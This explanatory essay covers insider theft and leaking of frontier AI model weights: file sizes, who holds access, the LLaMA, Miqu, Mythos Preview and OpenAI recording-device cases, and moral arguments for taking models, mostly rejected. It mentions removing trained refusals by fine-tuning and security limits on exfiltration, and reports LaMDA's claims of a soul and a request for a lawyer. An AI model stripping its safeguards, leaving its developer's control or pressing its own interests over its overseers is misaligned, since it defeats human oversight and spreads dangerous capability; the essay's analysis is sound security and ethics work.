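# Insider theft and leaking of frontier AI models: ethical motives and what deters them

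## What are a model's weights, and who inside a company could take them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence when its developer makes it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable models on servers they control and sell access to them, so customers send questions and receive answers without holding a copy of the model. An insider is an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access to a company's systems, premises or information. With the right access, an insider could copy the model and move it out of the company's control without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration. Although spies and thieves are the usual worry, the model might also be taken by a principled insider, someone who breaks the rules mainly because they believe it is morally right. Standard definitions of insider risk include that person too. *Misaligned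 AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces those definitions to authorised access plus damaging action, and the damage counts even if the insider thinks the action is right.

### A model as a file

An insider stealing a model would copy its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model turns text into a list of numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until those probabilities are good. After that, the developer can leave the weights unchanged, and anyone who has them and knows the order of the calculations has the model. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model produces its output.

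The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the space each one takes. For a model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or about one terabyte.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, also puts frontier models in the terabytes. RAND saw some benefit in this size, because a file that large is easier to notice leaving a company than a memo is, so limits on outbound data can help.

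A terabyte of weights is small enough to carry by hand. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory had moved to a classified network. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights. OpenAI had agreed to hand over that copy, but the model now runs on the laboratory's own chips, and a copy taken without permission would run the same way.

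### What a copy gives its holder, and what it does not

According to RAND, a person who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the plan of its layers) to use them, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. A copy of the weights is valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens with a finished model cost less than half a cent. These figures are for 2023 models, and both training and running costs have changed since.

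Anyone who holds a copy of the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that none of these controls apply to a downloaded copy. Developers also train refusals of dangerous requests into the weights, but a holder can remove them by training the model further, which is known as fine-tuning. *International AI Safety Report 2025* records that researchers have used fewer than 100 training examples to undo some protections on downloadable models.

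Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, making them available for anyone to download and copy. These are called open-weight models. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the developer has no central point from which to monitor the copies and no way to retract them. Removing the first upload doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. RAND therefore saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. Although the developer can't recover the weights, it may still be able to prove whose model it is. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests training the model to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase.

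Having a model's weights does not provide the computers needed to serve a large public. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users a day. Giving each of them one thousand-token answer would cost about $500,000 a day at RAND's upper figure of half a cent per answer. That price also assumes a large operator's efficiency, which a lone engineer would not have. Running a published frontier model therefore costs money even if the download is free, and the people best placed to use it at full size are companies, governments and others who already own or can rent the hardware.

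Weights also don't contain most of the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by a second RAND team (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a weight file, which is one usable model, from a training method, which can be used to build more. The team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Someone who had stolen that idea before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. The team acknowledges that weights do reveal some of the innovations behind them.

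A stolen copy doesn't include any improvements the developer makes later. How much that matters depends on what the copy is for, as Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris. For a country in an economic race, the model loses value as it ages, although it may still save years of work. But a better model released a few months later hardly matters to someone who wants to do one terrible thing that the stolen model already makes possible.

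### Why anyone would want one

Banerjee's short post argues that several motives for stealing a model are weak. Selling public access to it seems unprofitable, because the thief lacks the chips and scale to match the developer's prices. Studying the weights to learn how the developer trains its models would reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the model had been trained on the company's internal documents and could repeat them. A foreign state might pay $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts even this if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. The post finds two other motives stronger. One is misuse, where the buyer or thief removes the safeguards and uses the model for surveillance or weapons. The other is early access to an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research, since a lagging country could use it to catch up. Nevo adds amusement,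 which is apparently common among amateur hackers, and coercion, since some governments threaten an employee's family.

The last human motive Banerjee lists is release on ideological grounds, which Banerjee thinks is very unlikely, but the reasoning concerns outsiders. Activists who favor open software mostly lack the skill to break into a frontier developer. States have the skill but would face diplomatic consequences for publishing what they stole. This argument hardly applies to an employee with access, who has no need to break in.

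Nevo mentioned to Rodriguez and Harris three beliefs that such an insider might hold: that AI should be free for everyone to use, that the company should be more open about what its models can do, and that AI progress is dangerous and ought to slow down. Nevo gave these as examples of stories that an intelligence service might tell an employee whose views it had studied, so that the employee would hand over the weights and feel good about it. An insider with sincere motives could therefore still end up giving the weights to an intelligence service.

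Only the first of the three convictions is a reason to publish weights. Someone who wants openness about capabilities has reason to release test results and internal assessments. Publishing weights would let outsiders run their own tests, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists independent auditing among the benefits of open weights, but an auditor can test a model without the weights being public. Publication is least suited to slowing AI development. It might reduce the developer's revenue, but it would also give every rival the developer's best model, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a worse race between developers among the likely effects of weight theft.

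Even an insider who leaks weights out of a belief in free access would achieve less than it seems. The gap between open-weight and closed models has shrunk considerably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), so the public might gain only some months of earlier use. The smaller gap also shortens the head start that a release gives to people who mean harm. Whether the public benefit outweighs the harm is as much a moral question as a technical one.

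### Four different acts

People tend to use the word "leak" for several acts that differ in what leaves the building and who receives it.

The first is taking weights to keep or sell. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so the nearest example involves other AI secrets. US prosecutors charged a Chinese national in California with stealing AI trade secrets from Google, his employer, to start his own company in China (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Gain is also the motive in a newer dispute, in which OpenAI alleges that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI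 says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

Publishing weights is a separate act, because whoever does it gives up any chance of selling them. In 2024 someone anonymously uploaded a model by the French company Mistral to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer. The model was not Mistral's best and the company had shared it fairly freely, so the episode is weak evidence about closely guarded models.

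The third act is leaking documents to a journalist or straight to the public. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had authorised access to classified files and sent intelligence reports and diplomatic cables to online outlets. The fourth is reporting a danger to an authority that can act on it. For example, a safety tester at an AI company might find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and take the results to a regulator after a manager releases the model anyway.

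The imagined tester's case shows why the last two acts can often achieve an insider's ethical aim without the first two. The evidence is a few pages recording the test, its date, and the message in which the manager overruled it. A regulator or reporter can learn from those pages what the company knew and when. A terabyte of weights contains none of that information. The weights would let a specialist repeat the test, which has some value if the company denies the result, but supervised access to the model would work as well without spreading the dangerous capability. The exception is an insider whose whole aim is to give everyone the model, which no document can do.

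Leaking documents is also dangerous. Nobody can recall a published document either, and a few paragraphs explaining a training method could be worth more to a rival than the weights, if Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are right about where the lasting value lies. But an insider can limit the harm by choosing what to leak, for example by releasing a page about a suppressed test without the page about the method.

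### Who has access

In 2024 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the developers that took security most seriously. Nevo named three groups who need access for their jobs: people who develop the models, people who build the infrastructure, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model. But access can mean being able to put questions to a model, read the weights file, or control the machine that stores it.

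Researchers who train a model work with its weights directly. Some interpretability work may also require unrestricted reading of large parts of the weights file, although Nevo noted that people in the field dispute this. In RAND's judgement, most other uses do not require such access, so a company could let many researchers use a model but allow only a few to copy its weights. Infrastructure engineers look after the storage and servers, and may have wide permissions over these machines without needing any interest in what the model has learned.

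An executive may have no login to the weights but can approve access for others and knows the company's plans. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count executives among the people with critical technical knowledge, which makes their conversations a target. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, and the complaint does not include a motive.

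Contractors are formally outsiders, but in practice they are insiders. Edward Snowden reached classified files as a contractor for the US National Security Agency, and Harold Martin did so as an IT specialist at a defence contractor. Pistillo and colleagues list both cases. Cloud partners are further removed. Developers rent much of their computing from other companies, whose staff may control the buildings and hardware without having permission to read the data stored there. Other partners are customers who receive a copy of a model to run, as Los Alamos did. The Mistral upload came from an employee of such a customer.

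Companies themselves distinguish between these people. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a version of Anthropic's safety policy in which the company promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, defined as risk from insiders without access to the systems that process weights. "Sophisticated" insiders were out of scope at that level of protection. The promise therefore didn't cover engineers with standing access to those systems, who are the insiders that matter most here.

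Nevo uses a simple calculation to show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose a chief executive could be 98 percent sure that each of 50 employees would stay honest, which Nevo thinks no chief executive could be. If the employees' choices are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is nearly two in three. With 300 employees at a single company, the chance that nobody takes the weights drops to about 0.2 percent. But the 98 percent figure describes how confident a chief executive can be in an employee, not how often employees steal. Hundreds of people have access at several developers, and no theft had been confirmed by the end of 2025, so either thefts have gone undetected or the true risk per person is well below 2 percent. A spy's theft could stay hidden for years, but an insider who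 published the weights on principle could not hide the result, so low risk is the more likely explanation for the lack of confirmed thefts of that kind.

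## Has an insider ever taken or released an AI model?

Weights that a company had shared with selected outsiders have leaked onto the open internet at least twice, with Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and a Mistral model known as miqu in January 2024. Each leak likely came from someone who had received the model legitimately, which makes them an insider. Two cases from 2026 came closer to the frontier, but no weights are known to have left the companies. In one, a private chat group used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission. In the other, prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of bugging a conference room.

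### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times larger, on most of the tests Meta ran. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and approved applicants could download them under a non-commercial licence. Meta therefore relied on recipients not to share their copies.

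A week after the announcement, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it to others, so the file's availability doesn't depend on any single server. The four models have about 118 billion weights in total. At two bytes each, the weights take up about 236 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Someone then suggested that Meta add the torrent link to its public page for LLaMA's code to save bandwidth.

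Meta never publicly named the uploader. The obvious suspect is an approved researcher or someone using a researcher's access, but a Meta employee could also have done it. The motive is also uncertain. The uploader may have believed that AI should be free for everyone, or may have wanted to impress people on a message board.

Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests to websites, but these requests could do little about a torrent. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They warned that people could use the model for fraud, harassment and malware, and asked how Meta had assessed those risks before releasing it.

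The leak's benefits and harms are hard to separate from those of the authorised release. Within days of the torrent, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop, and the leak gave hobbyists without Meta's approval weights to run on it. But researchers already had lawful copies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) credits LLaMA's release with allowing a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors to begin work on large language models. A government programme could apply to Meta like any other research group, so this benefit did not depend on the leak.

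In July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent appeared, Meta published Llama 2, a better family of models that anyone who accepted its licence could download and most businesses could use commercially. Other developers later released open-weight models too, and Reese and colleagues list R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among them. The original LLaMA is now mostly of historical interest. If the uploader wanted the public to have a model of that quality, the leak made that happen a few months sooner at most, unless it also pushed Meta towards openness, which is possible but hard to show.

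### Miqu, January 2024

Miqu, the Mistral model already mentioned, reached the public by a similar route, and Mistral said how it happened. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded the 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face. Someone had quantised it, which means compressing it by storing each weight less precisely. At about five bits per weight, the model takes up roughly 44 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its own servers.

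Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that Miqu was Mistral's model and said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2, so the company could start working with a few customers quickly. Meta had already released Llama 2's weights, so the new material in the leak was Mistral's additional training. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer recognise its own model.

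Mensch's public statement named neither the employee nor the customer. In a comment on the model's Hugging Face page, Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, and did not demand that the files be removed. This was a mild response to the leak of a commercial model, probably because the leak did Mistral little harm. Mistral was about to release better models and had built part of its reputation on open weights. A developer whose business depended on a single secret model would be unlikely to react the same way.

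The only public evidence of the employee's motive is Mensch's word "over-enthusiastic", which comes from the company whose model was leaked. It suggests that the employee was excited about the model and wanted other people to have it. That is close to a belief in free access, but it is not a considered moral case for breaking a confidence. As with LLaMA, the secrecy did not last. Mistral let researchers download Mistral Large 2, a much stronger model, in July 2024, and in December 2025 it published Mistral Large 3 under a licence that allows commercial use.

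### Mythos Preview, April 2026: use without possession

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said it was too dangerous for general release because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences first. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic used the model to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

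A handful of people in a private Discord chat group got into the model on the day it was announced, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. One member worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic, and the group used that person's access. It then guessed the model's location with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training services. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

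The reported facts describe people using a model that stayed on somebody else's servers, though headlines called this a leak. They could send it requests and keep the answers, but nothing in the account suggests that they had the weights. Anthropic could therefore end their use by closing the route they had come in through, whereas Meta could not stop people who had downloaded LLaMA's weights by torrent from using them.

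Unauthorised use can still do damage. Anyone who uses Mythos to find an unpatched flaw will still know about it after losing access, and a day may be long enough to find one. But a shared login is nearly useless to an insider who wants to make a model available to everyone. It works only until the company notices, which will happen sooner as more people use it.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, and said that each additional person made a leak more likely. Nevo's calculation about employees uses the same reasoning, but Lindner's point concerns people who can use a model, who far outnumber those who can copy one. Lindner also inferred that China had already breached the model, since a random online group had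 managed it. That inference is weaker, because the group succeeded through a member who already had a contractor's access, and its success is no evidence that a foreign service had found such a person.

The group's motive is unclear. Its members spent weeks with a restricted model and attacked nobody, so they may just have been curious about it. No one in the reported account claimed a moral reason, such as showing the public that Anthropic's restrictions did not work.

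### The recording device at OpenAI, October 2026

The most serious public accusation against an employee of a frontier developer in 2026 concerns secretly recording conversations. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

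Tucker describes the evidence in the criminal complaint, which is circumstantial at first and then more direct. The room had no camera when the device was placed there, but cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him going in and checking behind the television. Staff also opened an unattended bag and found a similar device with his wallet and identification. OpenAI said it had used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from.

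The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors brought a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying *The Wall Street Journal*. His lawyer had earlier called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

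OpenAI said in October that it had "no indication" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the model, but the statement covers only those three kinds of material and reflects what OpenAI knew a few days after the arrest. Prosecutors have since alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Both accounts could be true, because an engineer might take plans and presentations without accessing the weights.

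Nobody has established why he wanted the recordings, if he made them. US officials treated the arrest as a counterintelligence success from the start, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that the material they had released by mid-October included no alleged motive and no allegation that a foreign government had directed him. The engineer's one-way flight to Saudi Arabia was scheduled for three days after the arrest. Prosecutors also cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and on 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026).

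Prosecutors said that the Saudi government had first paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and infant son, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked their journey. According to 凤凰网, Alfozan's lawyer replied that the man was her brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to return.

On 24 November Tse reversed his earlier decision and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Tse said that, for the moment, the case was not a "spy story", as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. He meant that the government had charged only interception. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was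 stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. Investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings, many of which might contain trade secrets, and AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to court records cited in Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). A device that sat behind a television for two days could hardly have produced all of that, so prosecutors are in effect alleging that he had a long habit of recording. They also quoted a message from May 2026 in which the royal contact told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. He replied "100", slang for complete agreement. That exchange would be as consistent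 with considering a job in Saudi Arabia as with spying.

KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing on the motion was due on 3 December. Alfozan's trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). Even a conviction might leave his motive unclear, because prosecutors can prove that someone intercepted a conversation without proving why. Someone gathering evidence of wrongdoing might also record executives, but neither his lawyers nor the prosecutors have publicly offered that explanation. His case is therefore poor evidence about principled insiders.

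### Has anyone done it on principle?

In none of these cases is an employee of a frontier developer known to have taken or published the developer's weights because they believed it was right. The two leakers who published weights probably worked elsewhere, and their reasons are unknown or known only second-hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed weight thefts, on moral grounds or otherwise.

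Insider cases could exist even though none is publicly known. A company that catches an employee copying a model has commercial reasons to dismiss the person quietly. An insider might also secretly give weights to a government or research group out of conviction, and neither side would want to announce it. Even an insider who publishes a model may stay anonymous, as the LLaMA uploader did.

The record is also short. Suppose that 1,000 people across the industry have been able to copy guarded weights for three years, which makes 3,000 person-years of opportunity. The figures are only illustrative, though Nevo's remark about hundreds of people at a single developer makes them plausible. Even if not one of those people had published a model, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest yearly risk compatible with that record, at 95 percent confidence, at three divided by the number of person-years:

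3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent per person per year.

If each of 1,000 people had a 0.1 percent chance of publishing a model each year, one model would be published a year on average, and the chance of three years without any would be about 5 percent. So the record is good evidence that such acts are rare for any one employee, but much weaker evidence that the whole industry will get through the next several years without one.

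When accusers allege a motive against a developer's own staff, it is usually money or a career. One example is Linwei Ding, the defendant in the Google trade-secrets case. Another is Xuechen Li, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued Li and accused him of taking confidential files before a move to OpenAI. The table groups the cases by motive.

| Motive | Case | Who had access | What left | Consequence |
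|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (alleged) | Linwei Ding, Google | Employee | Confidential files on AI computing | Criminal prosecution |
| Gain or career (alleged) | Xuechen Li, xAI | Employee | Confidential files (alleged) | Lawsuit by xAI |
| Enthusiasm, according to Mistral | Miqu, 2024 | Customer's employee | Compressed weights of an older model | Public copies; a request for credit |
| Unclear, perhaps curiosity | Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractor, who belonged to a chat group | Answers from the model; no weights reported | Investigation by Anthropic |
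| Unknown | LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved researcher | Weights of four models | Public copies; takedown requests |
| Not established | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | Employee | Recordings and files (alleged); no sign of weights | Dismissal; one charge; not guilty plea |

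## What moral reasons could an engineer have, and do they justify taking a model?

An engineer could cite at least five moral reasons for taking a frontier model: to break a concentration of power, to prove a danger that the company is hiding, to keep the model from someone who would misuse it, to share its benefits, or to rescue the model itself. Each is a reason to do something, but it is harder to show that taking the weights is the right thing to do.

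### What the reasons have to outweigh

Even ordinary whistleblowing (disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it) often strikes people as needing an excuse. Boot (2022) asks why in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*. One answer is that employees promise to keep their employer's secrets. Another, which Kumar and Santoro discuss in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, is that they owe loyalty to the organisation and to colleagues who might not approve of the disclosure.

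In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) argues that the moral weight of a promise depends partly on its content, so a gangster who promises to keep quiet about a murder has no duty to do so. A confidentiality agreement likewise gives an engineer little reason to hide a lethal defect. But a promise to protect a model's weights usually does carry moral weight, because they are valuable property and dangerous in the wrong hands. Taking them also breaks laws that a democratic legislature passed, and Delmas holds that obeying such laws respects decisions that citizens made together. The engineer therefore needs a strong reason to take them, and also needs to show that nothing less drastic would work.

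### Breaking a concentration of power

An engineer who feared what one company or state might do with a model could reason like this:

1. A company or state that alone controls a far more capable model could use it to dominate everyone else.
2. Courts, elections and competitors will not stop it in time.
3. Publishing the weights would end its sole control.
4. Domination would be worse than the misuse that publication makes possible.
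5. Publishing the weights is therefore justified.

People have acted on this reasoning before. Theodore Hall, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, feared an American monopoly and passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, later pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it. The staff did so because they believed secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and they accepted that publishing might help more countries build the bomb. In AI, the essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way a user can truly own an AI, instead of using it on a company's terms.

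But publishing a model does not take it away from the developer, which keeps its own copy, its computers and the staff training the next model. Rival companies and governments with the hardware to run it would benefit first, so an engineer who feared one dominant state might end up with three powerful states racing each other. *Open Questions On Open Weights* also points out that people who hold a model's weights can use it but can't improve on it as a frontier developer can.

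A defender could correctly reply that one capable rival is enough to break a monopoly. This argument is strongest when the developer has an unreleased model far ahead of everyone else's and plans to seize power with it. Even then, exposing the plan would probably do more good than publishing the model. Judges, legislators, soldiers and other employees can refuse to cooperate with a plan they know about, and they couldn't learn about it from the weights.

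The justification also depends on whose power the engineer is challenging. Delmas argues that citizens of a democracy have a strong duty to respect the way their state allocates power, while subjects of a tyranny have little or none. No electorate gave a company's executives power over others, so engineers owe them less deference than they owe a lawful government. That makes exposing the executives easier to justify, but it doesn't make publishing the weights more effective.

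### Proving a danger that the company hides

A different engineer might care about evidence:

1. The company knows that its model is seriously dangerous and conceals this.
2. People can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.
3. The company will deny any accusation that outsiders can't check.
4. If the weights are public, anyone with the skill and equipment can check.
5. Publishing the weights is therefore justified.

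Publishing a model to prove that it is dangerous also spreads the danger. As with the safety tester described earlier, an internal report is usually better evidence, and an examiner who doubts it can repeat the test on the company's servers.

That answer holds only if the model is still the same when the examiner arrives. Suppose a company had secretly trained its model to favour the owner's preferred candidate whenever a user asked about an election. After a complaint, it could retrain the model over a weekend, and nobody could reproduce the reported behaviour. A copy of the original would settle the dispute. This is a better reason for taking weights than any reason for publishing them, since it requires only one copy, held by a court or regulator able to guard it. Even here, a prompt legal order to preserve the model would secure the same evidence without an engineer taking anything.

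### Keeping the model from a harmful use or owner

Now suppose a developer agrees to supply its model to a security service that will use it to find and arrest peaceful dissidents. An engineer on the project might think:

1. The customer will use the model to do grave wrong.
2. Engineers who helped build it will share the guilt if they do nothing.
3. Taking the model would prevent the wrong.
4. Taking the model is therefore justified.

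This argument doesn't work for a model, because copying the file, unlike taking a gun, leaves the owner with the original. Publishing the file would give every other security service the same tool. The engineer could stop the customer only by destroying every copy, including the backups, which would also destroy whatever good the model could do. Dissidents trying to avoid the system would get more help from a description of it and the contract than from a public copy they could study.

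Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* contrasts two justifications for speaking out. One is that it starts a chain of events that prevents serious harm. The other, which the philosopher Michael Davis defends, is that people whose own work contributes to a wrong share the guilt for it, so they have a reason to reveal it even if they may not stop it. But an engineer can also end their part in the wrong by refusing the work or resigning. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project after deciding he had overestimated the German nuclear threat. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and Google chose not to renew the contract without anyone having to take the software.

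### Sharing the benefits

The simplest argument for release is generosity:

1. A frontier model could help billions of people with medicine, education and research.
2. An extra copy costs almost nothing, so withholding one wastes a benefit.
3. The company's interest in profit does not outweigh that benefit.
4. Publishing the weights is therefore justified.

The strength of this argument depends on why the company is withholding the weights. If the reason is commercial, the company is probably already selling access, so people who can pay can get most of the benefit. If the reason is that the model is dangerous, this is the case in which publishing the weights would do the most harm. The argument fits best when a company keeps a safe and useful model from people who cannot afford it, but cheap access might serve those people better than weights that need expensive hardware to run.

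*Open Questions On Open Weights* gives a more careful case for tolerating open models. It expects criminals to use them for hacking and takes bioterrorism seriously, but it predicts that governments will act after a small disaster and before a large one. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, and the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. An attacker made twice as effective by AI would still kill few people, but the attack would frighten governments into banning the models. The essay admits that AI may improve too fast for a small disaster to come first, going from doubling attackers' effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand before anyone attempts an attack.

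Even if the prediction is right, it supports tolerating only open models that trail the frontier. The essay relies on closed models staying about six months ahead of open ones, which would leave time to warn people and prepare for the danger of AI systems turning against them. An engineer who published a frontier model would remove that lead, so one of the better arguments for accepting open weights also counts against leaking the newest models.

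Six months of earlier access could still save lives, and someone defending the engineer's decision to take the model can fairly count those lives in its favor. But the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it, and the engineer has no way to ask them.

### Rescuing a system that may have moral standing

Something has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake, as a dog's do and a chair's don't. An engineer might believe this of a model:

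1. The model may be able to suffer, or may have other interests that matter.
2. The company is harming it or is about to delete it.
3. Nobody with authority will protect it.
4. Taking a copy would protect it.
5. Taking a copy is therefore justified.

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, came to believe something close to the first three of these in 2022. According to NPR (2022), his job was to find out whether LaMDA, an experimental Google chatbot, showed prejudice, for instance against particular religions. Lemoine, who also calls himself a Christian mystic priest, kept asking it about religion out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he said. Google said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews, and that the company had discussed his claims with him for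 many months and found them "wholly unfounded".

Lemoine then published conversations with LaMDA and talked to *The Washington Post* for a profile, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022). Google put him on paid leave. Its reasons, according to Fortune (2022), were that he had leaked confidential information, tried to hire a lawyer for LaMDA, and talked to members of the House Judiciary Committee about allegedly unethical conduct at Google. Lemoine disputed the claim about the lawyer, saying that LaMDA had asked him for an attorney and he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). CNN (2022) reported that Google dismissed him in July for breaking its employment and data security policies.

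Before losing access to his work account, he had also written to about 200 colleagues asking them to take good care of LaMDA. There is no sign that he tried to take the model. In everything he is known to have done, including the actions that broke Google's rules, he was asking other people to consider LaMDA's status and decide what to do about it.

Lemoine's evidence was weak, though. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) explains that he and a collaborator combined several chat sessions into one interview and edited some of their own prompts, but not LaMDA's replies. In one prompt, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, which invited agreement. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings and souls, so it can produce such descriptions whether or not it has either. Fortune reported that AI researchers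 almost unanimously thought he was wrong.

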